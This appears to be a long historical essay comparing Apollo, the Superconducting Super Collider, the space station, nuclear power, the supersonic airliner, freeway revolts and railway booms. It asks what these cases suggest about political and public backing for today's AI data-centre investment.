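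It is harder to tell how much the rivalry added to public support. In a 1967 Harris poll, 60% said they would oppose continuing the programme at its present rate if the Russians were not in space, HuffPost reports. Since 54% thought the programme wasn't worth $4 billion a year anyway, the absence of the Russians seems to add only six points to the opposition. The New Atlantis concludes from such comparisons that the rivalry increased support slightly. The effect was probably larger, because only the $4 billion question mentioned the cost. When Harris asked about the landing without giving a price, 46% were opposed, which would make the gap 14 points. But that question was about the landing and the Russian one was about the whole programme, so this comparison is also imperfect.

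The rivalry persuaded a president and Congress to start Apollo. Keeping them committed took more work, and even Kennedy had doubts. "Right now space has lost a lot of its glamour", he told Webb in September 1963. He worried about defending the programme in the 1964 election with no spectacular flight due for over a year, and wanted to present it as a matter of national security. Two days later, at the United Nations, he proposed a joint Moon expedition with the Soviet Union. The Space Review's *Murdering Apollo* raises the possibility that he was considering an end to the race, but nobody can be sure, because he publicly reaffirmed the programme the day before his assassination.

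Kennedy's death may have made Apollo safer. His successor, Lyndon Johnson, strongly supported the programme, and Webb sometimes told politicians that the landing would be a fitting tribute to Kennedy. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* describes how Webb lobbied for Johnson's civil rights bill as a personal favour, then drew on Johnson's gratitude when NASA needed help. Webb had also deliberately inflated the early cost estimates so that NASA could still reach the Moon if Congress gave it less than it asked for.

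NASA's spending created supporters. The agency spent 80 to 90% of its budget on contracts, and the number of contractor employees rose from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965. New centres in Texas and Mississippi and a much larger launch site in Florida gave several states a stake in the programme. But the jobs were concentrated. According to Michaud's regional figures for 1966, more than three quarters were in the Far West, the Southeast and the Mideast, including over 40% in the Far West. These workers could not protect the programme for long, and by June 1971 more than 70% of the contractor jobs had gone.

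The deadline probably mattered more than historians of public opinion acknowledge. Kennedy had promised a landing within the decade, so anyone who wanted to cut the budget in 1964 had to accept some blame if the country missed the date. Webb told Kennedy that a cut would delay the landing by at least a year, and that with cuts in two successive years NASA would have only "a fighting chance" of meeting the deadline. Few public programmes can show the effect of a cut so clearly. After the landing, NASA could no longer use this argument and had no new deadline to replace the old one.

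### What wore it down

Influential people opposed Apollo from the start. Former president Dwight Eisenhower said that anyone who would spend $40 billion on a race to the Moon for prestige was "nuts". Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, argued in 1963 that the money should go to research on problems such as cancer. *Scientific American* describes objections in Congress from Democrats who wanted more for social programmes and Republicans who wanted a smaller government.

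These objections gained force as the Vietnam War grew and riots broke out in American cities. Launius reports that most Americans preferred to spend federal money on pollution, job training and poverty before human spaceflight. He quotes a *Newsweek* article that said the war and the desperate condition of the poor made space flight look like "an embarrassing national self-indulgence". A fire that killed three astronauts in January 1967 also damaged NASA's reputation for competence. These causes are difficult to separate because they coincided and the planned decline in spending had already begun.

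The Soviet threat also faded as a reason to spend after the United States won the race to the Moon in 1969, and nobody in Washington could offer a comparable reason for an eighth or ninth landing. In its budget proposal for fiscal 1974, NASA requested no more money for Apollo because the programme had met its objectives.

### Can unpopular projects survive?

Apollo survived despite being unpopular, even when NASA's whole budget, of which Apollo was a part, reached about 0.8% of GDP. Cowing (2018), in *NASA's Quest for Human Spaceflight Popular Appeal*, quotes a later study by Launius, who concluded that public support mattered less to NASA than most people had claimed and that a small base of supporters sustained the agency. But a single case is weak evidence about unpopular projects in general, especially when people remember it because it succeeded. A fair test would include projects that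 governments abandoned.

The public also had to tolerate Apollo for only about a decade, and the expensive part was shorter. Congress had to approve roughly five very large budgets, from fiscal 1963 to fiscal 1967. NASA spent 90% of the decade's construction money before 1966, so by the time opinion turned more firmly against the programme, the launch pads and test stands were already built and stopping would have recovered little of that money.

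The opposition was also mild. People told pollsters they would rather spend the money on something else, but few had a reason to act on that view. Apollo didn't add a charge to anyone's electricity bill, and most Americans lived nowhere near a launch site. Critics wrote editorials and gave speeches, but there wasn't much of a backlash. Apollo is therefore good evidence that a programme can outlast unfavourable polls when few people feel strongly about the issue, but it offers little evidence on whether a programme can outlast organised opponents with votes on a county board.

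Apollo's unpopularity was bearable because the program had an end date. The AI build-out doesn't need a yearly vote in Congress, but it has no such date. Webb could promise Kennedy that spending would fall after 1965, while Amazon and Alphabet expect to spend even more in 2027. Even a company that stopped expanding would have to keep replacing its servers. The closest parallel to the build-out may be the missions that NASA had to cancel, which needed more money after the public had already seen a landing.

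## Why did Congress cancel the Super Collider and keep the space station?

Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in October 1993, after the federal government and Texas had spent about $2 billion on it. That June, the House of Representatives had kept NASA's planned space station by a single vote and voted the next day to kill the collider. The station cost more and its budget had grown faster, so Congress can't have been acting only to save money.

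### What the collider was for

The collider was a machine for basic physics. Two beams of protons would have circled in opposite directions through a 54-mile oval tunnel around Waxahachie, Texas, then smashed together at more than 20 times the energy of the best American machine. Physicists hoped to find the Higgs boson, a particle that theory required to explain why other particles have mass. In *Risks and Benefits of Building the Superconducting Super Collider*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, Webre (1988) told Congress to expect no practical use from the results any time soon.

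Supporters promised practical benefits anyway. The historian Daniel Kevles recounts in *Good-bye to the SSC* that a deputy energy secretary credited the collider's magnets with making magnetic resonance imaging possible, and that the Nobel laureate Nicolaas Bloembergen contradicted such claims in testimony to Congress. Supporters also said the machine would put the United States back ahead of CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. This argument made it awkward to ask Europe for money later.

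### Why the cost figures differ

The often-cited increase in the collider's cost, from $4.4 billion to $11 billion, overstates the growth because the two figures treat inflation differently.

| Date | Estimate | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | $4.4 billion | Accelerator, detectors, research and preparation, in 1988 dollars |
| 1987 | $5.3 billion | The same plan, with expected inflation |
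| 1989 | $5.9 billion | The total construction cost that Congress accepted |
| January 1991 | $8.25 billion | A more cautious design, without $1.2 billion of related costs |
| May 1993 | over $11 billion | The 1991 design, the related costs and a three-year delay |

The first two rows describe the same estimate. *October 1993*, a history column from the American Physical Society, attributes the difference between them to the detectors, the instruments that record the collisions. But Webre's breakdown of the $4.4 billion already includes $719 million for detectors.

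The largest identifiable increase came in late 1989, when the collider's designers decided they needed roughly $2 billion more to be confident that the machine would work as intended, according to Riordan (2016). The final figure is mostly addition. Rezendes (1993), in *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion*, testified for the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits programmes for Congress. The Department of Energy had left out $1.2 billion, including $543 million for detectors, and President Clinton's first budget proposed spreading the work over three more years. That would have lowered the annual bill but added at least $1.6 billion to the total:

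$8.25 billion + $1.2 billion + $1.6 billion = $11.05 billion

The cost had slightly more than doubled from $5.3 billion. Steven Weinberg, a Nobel laureate who campaigned for the collider, thought it didn't deserve its reputation for overspending. According to Physics Today's *Steven Weinberg in the New York Review of Books* (2012), he blamed Congress for never providing enough money each year to keep the work on schedule. The figures only partly support his view. The proposed delay accounts for $1.6 billion of a $5.75 billion increase, and the redesign accounts for more than that. Some of the rest may reflect an earlier slip in the completion date, from 1996 to 1999.

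### How the votes went

In 1989, the House voted 331 to 92 to go ahead with building the collider. Over the next four years, it voted four times on whether to cancel the project. The table compares those four votes with votes on the space station.

| House vote | To cancel | To keep | Share voting to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collider, 1991 | 165 | 251 | 40% |
| Collider, June 1992 | 232 | 181 | 56% |
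| Collider, 24 June 1993 | 280 | 150 | 65% |
| Collider, 19 October 1993 | 282 | 143 | 66% |
| Station, 1992 | 181 | 237 | 43% |
| Station, 23 June 1993 | 215 | 216 | 50% |
| Station, 28 June 1993 | 196 | 220 | 47% |
| Station, June 1994 | 155 | 278 | 36% |

The collider survived its first defeat because the Senate supported it. Negotiators from the two chambers put $517 million for it into the final bill for 1993, which infuriated its opponents in the House. In September 1993, the Senate voted 57 to 42 to keep it, and the negotiators again restored the money. This time the House refused to accept their decision. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) review *Looking Back* (1993), published within days, suggests that the collider's supporters had overreached by shutting critics out of the negotiations and then asking for full funding. The vote became partly about whether a few senior members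 could overrule the House.

Many participants blamed the 1992 election, which brought more than 110 new members to the House with a mandate to cut spending. In October 1993, 81 of the 113 new members who voted opposed the collider. But according to Kevles, returning members also rejected it, by 200 to 111.

In the new Congress, support fell almost as much for the station as for the collider. Between 1992 and June 1993, the share voting to cancel rose by about nine percentage points for the collider and almost seven for the station. The collider did worse in 1993 mainly because the share voting to cancel it had already been 13 points higher than the station's in 1992. Its biggest loss of support came between the 1991 and 1992 votes, when the share voting to cancel jumped by more than 16 points.

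The Soviet Union had collapsed in that year, the economy was weak, and Japan had still not offered any money. A 1990 law had capped the budget category that included research, so other scientists could see that the collider might take money from their own grants. Kevles describes how eminent physicists in other fields, including the Nobel laureates Philip Anderson and Robert Schrieffer, argued against the collider before Congress. By May 1992, critics such as Jeffreys (1992), of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, were already using the $11 billion figure.

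### What Congress threw away

The Super Collider was about 20% complete when Congress canceled it, and contractors had dug 14.7 miles of tunnel, according to Time. Other accounts range from 10 to 19 miles. The government had bought 16,000 acres and nearly 200 homes, and had demolished the community of Boz to make room for a laboratory campus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Costly Monument to 'Big Science' Difficulties*. In March 1994, the Energy Department estimated that shutting the project down would cost $568 million, not including a $539 million refund that Texas demanded.

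The money already spent on the collider did not protect it from cancellation. In April 1992, GAO's *Concerns About the Superconducting Super Collider* predicted that funding was more likely to continue as construction advanced, even if costs rose and other countries didn't pay. The House voted to cancel the project two months later. About $9 billion of the collider's cost was still to come, whereas NASA had already built most of what it needed for Apollo by the time opinion turned more firmly against that program.

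Sunk costs alone don't explain why Congress kept the station. NASA had spent $9 billion on it by June 1993 and needed another $16.5 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Again OKs Smaller Space Station* (1993). Cancelling it would therefore have saved more than cancelling the collider, both in total and per year ($2.1 billion against about $640 million). The station's estimated cost had climbed from $8 billion in 1984 to more than $35 billion before Clinton ordered a smaller design.

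### Jobs and the states that had them

The most popular explanation for the different outcomes is that the station employed more people in more places. AIP's review quotes a spokesman for the collider who called it "big enough to be visible", but too small for its jobs to protect it. Scientific American's *Science Is the 99 Percent* reports that Weinberg held a similar view. Jacobs (2012) quotes Weinberg recalling a senator's prediction that the collider would have a hundred supporters in the Senate until the government chose a site, and two afterwards.

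The votes contradict this claim, though Weinberg thought it was nearly right. The government picked Waxahachie in November 1988. The House gave the collider 331 votes the following year, and the Senate supported it by comfortable margins in 1992 and 1993. The choice of site probably mattered later, when money was short and the collider needed members who would fight for it.

The collider's money was less widely spread than its supporters claimed. They cited 20,000 contracts across most of the states, but Kevles found that five states received the vast majority of the procurement money: Texas, California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts. Of these, only Texas gave the collider majority support in the House. AIP's *House Vote on Termination of the SSC* (1993) lists 143 votes for the collider, including 27 from Texas's 30 members, 18 from California's 52, and only nine from the 61 members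 for New York, Illinois and Massachusetts. Illinois had also lost the competition for the site, which probably weakened its support.

California is the best place to compare the two projects because it had contracts for both. In its House delegation, 34 members supported the station on June 28, nearly twice as many as supported the collider in October. California companies employed more than 4,000 people on the station, and two of its three main contractors were in the state. The delegations from Alabama, Florida and Texas, which had much of the remaining work, supported the station almost unanimously, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Space Station by 1 Vote* (1993).

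Spreading money thinly across many states seems to have done little for either project. NASA told Charles Schumer, then a representative from New York, that the station provided 153 jobs in the state, and he quoted the figure on the House floor as a reason to cancel it (AIP, *Excerpts from House Debate on Space Station Appropriations*, 1993). Contracts appear to protect a project where many local jobs depend on it, and placing a few in every state helps much less.

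### Foreign partners and the end of the Cold War

The government had promised Congress that other countries would contribute $1.7 billion to the collider. By late 1992 it had received about $15 million, and the Energy Department was confident of only $400 million by 1999. The station already had foreign partners, and Clinton's redesign aimed in part to keep commitments to them, according to *Clinton Orders Yet Another Space Station Redesign*.

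Riordan thinks a large contribution from Japan might have saved the collider. He reports that in early 1993 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, circulated a draft letter in which Clinton would ask Japan for $1 billion. Clinton's advisers objected, partly because Japan might conclude that he cared more about the collider than about Japanese aid to Russia. Clinton never sent the letter. Kevles gives less weight to the lack of foreign money, because Congress wanted other countries to pay but didn't want to give them the jobs or the technology.

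Kevles considers the end of the Cold War decisive. Physicists had enjoyed generous funding since 1945 because politicians associated them with national security, but the collider had no military use. Senator Dave Durenberger of Minnesota said he would have been willing to keep funding it if the country still faced a scientific rival like the Soviet Union. The end of the Cold War helps explain why support for the collider collapsed after 1991, but it explains the station's survival less well. President Reagan had announced the station during the Cold War, and it too lost its Soviet rival. Supporters of both projects responded by promoting them as a source of work for people who had lost jobs in the defence industry.

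### Scandal and lobbying

The collider's managers gave its opponents plenty to criticize. The contractor, a consortium of research universities, produced its first monthly report from a proper cost-tracking system in December 1992, and the figures were still unreliable in June 1993. That month, investigators found spending on parties and alcohol, and $56,000 for potted plants. Senator Malcolm Wallop of Wyoming, who was sympathetic to the project, said small scandals were about the only part of it that members of Congress could understand.

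These stories came too late to explain the collider's first defeat, a 1992 House vote to cancel it. The station also had serious management problems, but Clinton endorsed a plan to cut its managers by 30% and put one company in charge. Louis Stokes, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for NASA's budget, made his support conditional on those changes. Nobody offered members a similar overhaul of the collider before the June vote.

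The Clinton administration worked much harder for the station than for the collider. NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, made more than 100 phone calls to wavering members in the 36 hours before the first vote. Vice President Al Gore went to the Capitol, and before the second vote he summoned more than two dozen new Democrats to the White House. For the collider, Clinton sent a letter to a committee and Gore held a conference call with twelve Democrats from Texas, as AIP's *White House Expresses Strong Support for SSC* (1993) reports, but most Texans in Congress already supported the project.

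Lobbying could easily have decided the 216 to 215 vote that saved the space station. It would have been much less likely to save the collider, which needed 66 members to change sides in June and 70 in October. President George H. W. Bush's administration had lobbied hard for the collider in 1992 and still lost. The station won by a wider margin five days after its first vote, mostly because 19 fewer members voted against it, some of whom were absent from an unusual Monday session. Its supporters gained only four votes.

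The historians Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb argue in *Tunnel Visions* (2015) that physicists took on a project too large for them to manage or defend, and that a smaller machine at an existing laboratory would probably have survived. This is plausible for the collider, but Congress kept the space station, which was larger. A project may be most vulnerable when it is expensive enough to attract attention but too small to have defenders in many districts. That explanation fits both cases better than the idea that Congress cancels whatever costs the most, though two cases can't establish a rule.

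### The public's part

Polls on the collider itself are hard to find, and there is little sign that most Americans had strong opinions about it. AIP's review calls it a safe assumption that even in Congress, few members could have described the collider's purpose.

Public opinion mattered less directly. Voters in 1992 were angry about the federal deficit, and new members wanted to show that they had listened. *A senate victory would turn the tide after house defeat*, published in *Science* in July 1993, included a poll of House members who had switched sides since the previous year. Most said they still approved of the collider but felt obliged to use their vote to attack the deficit. A Democratic leader in the House thought members needed to "symbolize their opposition to spending". The deficit was about $300 billion, so cancelling the collider, which cost $640 million a year, would reduce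 it by roughly 0.2%.

If Congress had followed public opinion about the two projects, the station should have been in more danger than the collider. In September 1993, 41% of Americans told Gallup they wanted to reduce NASA's budget and 10% wanted to end it. Only 43% thought the agency was doing a good or excellent job, a record low that came just after it lost a spacecraft on its way to Mars. The following June, the House voted 278 to 155 to keep the station. The deficit was a prominent issue, and cancelling the collider became a convenient way for legislators to respond to it. The collider faced no backlash like the one local residents have organised against data centres.

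### What applies to AI

The biggest difference between the collider and private AI spending is that Congress had to approve the collider's funding every year. Both chambers had to agree, so the House could kill the project even though the Senate and the president wanted to continue. Opponents of private AI spending would normally need both chambers and the president to agree on a new law.

CERN's collider shows how much a yearly vote can matter. Its cost rose from 2.8 billion Swiss francs in 1996 to more than 4.3 billion in 2009, and it had serious technical failures. But Riordan and colleagues point out that it faced no annual threat of cancellation, because a council of member governments handled its problems, usually by consensus. CERN finished the machine and used it to find the Higgs boson. AI companies are even more independent of legislators, but they depend on investors who can change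 their minds faster than a council of governments.

The collider is a better guide to government support for AI companies, such as sales-tax exemptions and federal loans. A legislator under pressure over household bills or a budget deficit may want to cut a tax break for Microsoft, even if the saving is small and the legislator has nothing against AI. Political support for such measures can also disappear quickly. The collider's share of the House vote fell from 78% to 44% in three years.

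Taxpayers everywhere paid for the collider while Texas got most of the benefit, so Texas defended it even though some Texans lost their homes. A data centre's neighbours, by contrast, live with the noise and construction while much of the profit goes to shareholders elsewhere. Building data centres in more states might therefore create more opponents as well as more defenders, unless the people near each site think it brings them benefits worth keeping.

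## What do nuclear power and other large projects add?

Nuclear power resembles AI more closely than Apollo or the Super Collider does. Private companies built most American reactors, people lived near the plants, households paid for them through electricity bills, and many people feared a catastrophe. Most of the money needed no yearly vote in Congress, but American utilities still stopped ordering reactors after 1978. Public opposition was only part of the reason.

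### Orders fell before public support did

In the 1960s, manufacturers lost heavily on some of the first large reactors because they sold them at fixed prices below what the plants cost. Orders peaked in 1973. Utilities had ordered 251 reactors by 1978 and had cancelled 100 by the end of 1982, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983). The opinion figures below come from the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984), a study for Congress.

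| Year | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled | National opinion on building more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 25–30% opposed |
| 1973 | 41 | 0 | 25–30% opposed |
| 1974 | 28 | 7 | 25–30% opposed |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 25–30% opposed |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | Just over half in favour, 28% opposed |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | Just over half in favour, 28% opposed |
| 1978 | 2 | 14 | Just over half in favour, 28% opposed |
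| 1979 | 0 | 8 | Support falls sharply after March |
| 1980 | 0 | 16 | |
| 1981 | 0 | 6 | |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | About a third in favour, over half opposed |

Orders for nuclear plants fell by 86% in 1975, when supporters of nuclear power still clearly outnumbered opponents. More than half of the 100 cancellations came before 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident.

From 1960 to 1972, demand for electricity grew by about 7% a year, fast enough to double in ten years, and utilities planned for that to continue. The oil embargo of 1973 then pushed up prices and slowed the economy. Over the next decade, demand grew by an average of only 2.5% a year, fast enough to double in 28 years. Many utilities had ordered plants they would not need for a long time.

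The plants also became much more expensive. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, average construction costs more than doubled during the 1970s, after adjusting for inflation, and plants still under construction were expected to cost another 80% more. The average construction time rose from five years to ten, and interest accumulated throughout. New safety rules raised costs for every builder, but the most expensive unfinished plant was expected to cost more than four times as much as the cheapest, mostly because some managers were much better than others.

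Costs did not have to rise that fast. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* covers 349 reactors and finds much milder cost growth in many countries outside the United States and France. Earlier studies had looked at only 26% of the reactors built worldwide, mostly in those two countries.

### What Three Mile Island changed

On March 28, 1979, faulty equipment and operators' mistakes caused a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania to lose cooling water, which destroyed part of its core. Little radioactivity escaped. Two days later, the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and the advice stood for ten days.

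*Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, an article from the research institute Resources for the Future, follows the polls over the nine months after the accident. Before the accident, supporters of building more plants led opponents by 26 percentage points in the Harris poll. The lead fell to one point within weeks and recovered to 19 by August. Opponents moved ahead twice in the autumn, around the time a presidential commission reported on the accident, but by January 1980 supporters were ahead again, by 12 points.

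After the Three Mile Island accident, 23% of people wanted to shut all nuclear plants and 60% did not, according to a poll cited in HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*. Beliefs about safety hardly changed. The share calling the plants very or somewhat safe was 64% in October 1978 and 67% the week after the accident.

Opinion about local plants had changed before the accident. In October 1978, Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their own community by 56% to 35%, a sharp reversal from previous years, and responses to a similar question soon after the accident were almost the same. A forecaster watching only the national question would have missed this shift. The national results also depended heavily on wording. Across twelve questions that linked new plants to safety, opposition varied by 40 points with the amount of reassurance in the question.

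After the accident, opposition to nuclear power rose considerably in Canada and Sweden, barely changed in Japan and West Germany, and may have fallen in France, according to Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World*.

In the United States, the more lasting decline in support came later. The sociologist Eugene Rosa analysed 26 years of polls and found that opinion was fairly evenly divided after the accident, and that opposition grew strongly in the early 1980s (reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*). By then, further mishaps and large cost overruns were also in the news, so the decline can't be blamed on the accident alone.

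Support for nuclear power took decades to recover. It was 45% in 1999, ten points lower than in 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says*, and Gallup found the public split 49% to 49% in 2019. Bisconti Research's *Public Opinion and Communications about Nuclear Energy* reports record support in recent years, but the firm's surveys have outside sponsors and its figures may be higher than other pollsters'.

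### Courts, ballots and state capitals

Opponents had begun winning in court well before the accident. In July 1971, a federal appeals court ruled in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland that the Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed reactors, had to weigh environmental effects much more widely. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986) describes how such requirements lengthened licensing. A long delay could hurt even a utility that eventually won, because it was paying interest on an unfinished plant.

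States could also stop the construction of nuclear plants. In 1976, California's legislature barred new reactors until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of the waste. The nuclear industry argued that federal law overrode the ban, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1983 because California had justified it on economic grounds. Only the federal government could regulate radiation safety, but states could still decide whether they needed a plant. By 1984, utilities in ten states could not get a licence for a new reactor until they met conditions of this kind.

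Voters were slower to turn against nuclear power. Seven states held referendums on restricting it in 1976, and all seven measures failed, most by about two to one. Of the next seven restrictive measures, from 1978 to 1982, four passed. None of those four closed a working plant, and Maine voters twice chose to keep theirs. People seem to have been more willing to reject a new reactor than to give up one already supplying their electricity.

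*The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991) emphasises how completely nuclear power's image reversed. In 1955, Americans expected electricity "too cheap to meter", but two decades later they thought nuclear power was dangerous and somehow devious. To restore its reputation, the industry planned to spend about $27 million on a public education campaign in 1983, while groups critical of nuclear power were spending about $4 million a year. But a poll that year found that people considered the consumer advocate Ralph Nader very believable on energy, and nuclear industry associations much less so.

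Politicians' support didn't help much either. In March 1982, 76% of members of Congress favoured expanding nuclear power, but utilities, which decided whether to order reactors, had stopped ordering them.

### Who paid for the reactors

Customers often noticed the cost of a nuclear plant only when it opened, because many states did not let the utility charge for it until then. Utilities then added the whole investment to electricity rates at once, which they called rate shock.

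A hypothetical utility finishes a $3 billion plant that will last 30 years, and regulators let it earn 10% a year on the construction cost it has not yet recovered. In the first year, customers pay $400 million, made up of $300 million for the return and $100 million for depreciation. After 20 years, $1 billion remains to be recovered, so the yearly charge has fallen to $200 million. Customers pay most when the plant is new, and a cost overrun raises the charge in every year.

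Many people also paid for plants that never opened. Utilities had spent about $10 billion on the 100 cancelled reactors. The Energy Information Administration estimated who would bear the cost of a typical cancellation if the utility recovered its money over ten years, the most common arrangement. Its central estimates, which are rounded, were 28% for shareholders, 30% for ratepayers and 43% for taxpayers, who would pay because the utility could deduct the loss from its taxable income. People with little or no say in the decision to build would therefore pay nearly three quarters of the cost.

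Some states did not allow this. Oregon's voters had barred utilities from charging for property that wasn't serving customers, so the state's commissioner made shareholders bear the cost of three cancelled reactors. Komanoff (1985), an energy analyst critical of the industry, expected losses on reactors finished, cancelled or still under construction after 1982 to reach as much as $100 billion, and described investors, customers and regulators as already fighting over who would pay. A similar dispute could follow if utilities build power plants for data centres that then use less electricity than promised.

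### The regulator and the industry's own inspectors

Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before the accident, in a safety reform that passed while the public still mostly supported nuclear power. Critics had complained for years that the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Congress split those jobs in a law of October 1974, and the new regulator began work the following January.

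After the accident, the commission stopped issuing operating licences for about ten months. It also began to require an approved evacuation plan before a plant could open, which gave local governments a power that few had expected. In 1983, Suffolk County, on Long Island, concluded that the area around the Shoreham plant could not be evacuated safely, and it refused to take part in a plan. The owner finished the plant for more than $5 billion, never ran it commercially, and agreed in 1989 to give it up.

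The industry also started to inspect itself. In 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff to examine each plant and reports privately to the plant owner's chief executive. The utilities had a strong motive to cooperate. Cleaning up Three Mile Island would cost its owner about $1 billion, of which property insurance covered only $300 million. The Office of Technology Assessment described every reactor as "hostage, in a sense, to the poorest performing units", since an accident at one company's plant could bring new rules or shutdowns for all the others.

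*Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development* treats this self-governance as a new era for the industry. Along with experience and commercial pressure, self-governance helped raise American reactors' output from less than 60% of their potential around 1980 to about 90% two decades later.

### How much of the decline was public opinion?

Utilities told federal researchers why they had cancelled the 100 reactors, often giving more than one reason. For 52 reactors they cited lower demand forecasts, for 44 trouble raising money, for 38 changing regulation and for 18 cheaper alternatives. State authorities refused permission for only six. The utilities' demand forecasts had fallen steeply, though they may also have preferred to blame the economy rather than their own management.

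Low demand would have hurt any kind of power plant, and utilities also cancelled 39 coal, oil and gas units. But the cancelled nuclear capacity was nearly five times as large. Reactors cost more and took longer to build, which made them riskier when demand was uncertain. Some of that extra cost and delay came from safety and environmental rules, which public concern had encouraged. Opposition therefore affected the economics, so the two causes can't be fully separated.

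The timing still suggests that economics was the main cause of the fall in orders. According to Holl and colleagues, utilities nationwide had in effect stopped buying reactors by the time Jimmy Carter became president in 1977, when most polls still showed more support than opposition. Public opinion probably mattered more afterwards, when it helped opponents block particular plants and gave utilities another reason not to order again if demand recovered. In 1989, GAO cited both higher costs and strong public opposition as reasons utilities were not ordering.

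The reactors that opened kept running. Nuclear power's share of American electricity rose from about 10% in 1977 to about 20% in 1988, when 110 reactors had operating licences, even as the industry lost public support. But over the longer run, most of the planned expansion never happened. By October 2023, cancelled plans amounted to 172 gigawatts, more than all the country's operating, retired and prospective nuclear capacity combined, according to Global Energy Monitor's *U.S. nuclear power cancellations outpace existing and future capacity* (2023).

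If AI spending fell after a few years of growing opposition, the nuclear case would be a reason to check first whether customers were buying less AI than the companies had forecast. Many people would otherwise credit the opponents.

### The supersonic airliner

President Kennedy announced in 1963 that the United States would build a supersonic airliner to compete with Concorde, which Britain and France had agreed to build the year before. The government would pay at least three quarters of the development cost, and the manufacturer, eventually Boeing, would pay the rest.

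An aircraft flying faster than sound makes a loud boom that people hear all along its path. In 1964, the Federal Aviation Administration tested how people would react by having military jets fly at supersonic speed over Oklahoma City several times a day for six months. By the end, about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with the booms. The tests were meant to reassure the public, but they gave opponents some of their best evidence. Environmental groups campaigned against the noise and possible damage to the upper atmosphere, and several prominent economists doubted that airlines would buy enough aircraft to repay the government.

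Both chambers of Congress voted in March 1971 to end funding for the American supersonic airliner, although President Nixon strongly supported it. The Senate vote was 51 to 46, and the government had already spent roughly $1 billion. Supporters' warnings about competition from Concorde proved exaggerated. Concorde entered service in 1976, but only 14 ever flew for airlines.

As with the collider, one lost budget vote was enough to end the project. Private money might not have saved it, because the government banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973, which would have ruined much of the market.

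### The freeway revolts

Congress began funding the Interstate highway programme on a large scale in 1956. The programme paid 90% of the cost of new freeways, mostly out of fuel taxes, so states had little reason to refuse the money. The people who lost most lived along the urban routes. The Department of Transportation estimates that federal road building displaced more than 475,000 households, many of them in poor or Black neighbourhoods.

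San Francisco's residents were among the first to stop planned freeways. California could not close city streets for a freeway without the city's agreement, and in 1959 the city's supervisors withdrew their support for seven of the ten planned routes. In Massachusetts, Governor Francis Sargent halted most new highway building around Boston in 1970. In 1971, the Supreme Court sided with Memphis residents who were trying to keep an Interstate out of Overton Park. By then, federal law prohibited routes through parks if there was a reasonable alternative.

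From 1973, Congress let cities give up a disputed Interstate segment and spend the federal money on public transport instead. This made it much easier for a mayor to oppose a road, because the city no longer lost the funds.

The freeway revolts saved many neighbourhoods, but the United States still built more than 40,000 miles of Interstate. Results also depended on who lived along the route. Organised residents with access to lawyers and politicians often won, while freeways went through Overtown in Miami and Rondo in St Paul, both centres of Black life.

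### Railway booms

In the 1840s, British investors put large sums into railways. They could buy a share with a small deposit and pay the rest in instalments during construction. Each line needed its own Act of Parliament to take land, so landowners could object in Parliament, and companies usually paid them generously to drop their objections. In 1846 alone, Parliament authorised thousands of miles of track, but companies never built about a third of it.

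The historian Andrew Odlyzko estimates that railway construction reached about 7% of Britain's national income in 1847. The four largest AI companies' worldwide spending in 2026 is roughly a third as large relative to American GDP. Railway shares were already falling by 1847, and by 1850 they had lost more than half their value. Many families had to keep paying instalments on shares that were worth less than they owed. But the network grew from about 2,000 miles in 1844 to about 6,000 in 1850, and trains still use much of it.

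The American railway booms later in the century are a better guide to political backlash. Private investors supplied most of the capital, but the federal government also gave railways about 130 million acres of land. Farmers who depended on a single line complained that it overcharged them. In the 1870s, several Midwestern states passed laws limiting what railways and grain warehouses could charge, and in 1877 the Supreme Court upheld them. The Court restricted the states' power over interstate traffic in 1886, and Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887.

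None of this stopped construction. Track mileage rose from about 70,000 in 1873 to more than 190,000 in 1900. Financial panics in 1873 and 1893 did far more to slow construction, and the second left bankrupt companies holding about a quarter of the mileage. The angriest customers wanted fairer prices on a service they needed, so they did not want to shut it down. AI users and electricity ratepayers might make similar demands.

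Railway investors lost their money, but the rails lasted for decades afterward. AI servers wear out far sooner, so a crash in AI investment would leave behind buildings and power lines but much less equipment that was still useful.

### How often large projects go over budget

Bent Flyvbjerg, an economic geographer, has compiled the best-known statistics on cost overruns. In 2002, he and two colleagues compared forecast and actual costs for 258 completed transport projects in 20 countries. Nine out of ten cost more than forecast, and actual costs across the whole sample averaged 28% above forecast after adjusting for inflation.

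*How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, uses a much larger database of more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries. Only 8.5% met both budget and schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. On average, costs exceeded the budget by 120% for nuclear power plants, 39% for railways and 16% for roads, but only 1% for solar farms. Flyvbjerg attributes much of the difference to repetition, because builders of solar farms install the same parts thousands of times. A company that builds many data centres to a standard design may benefit in the same way.

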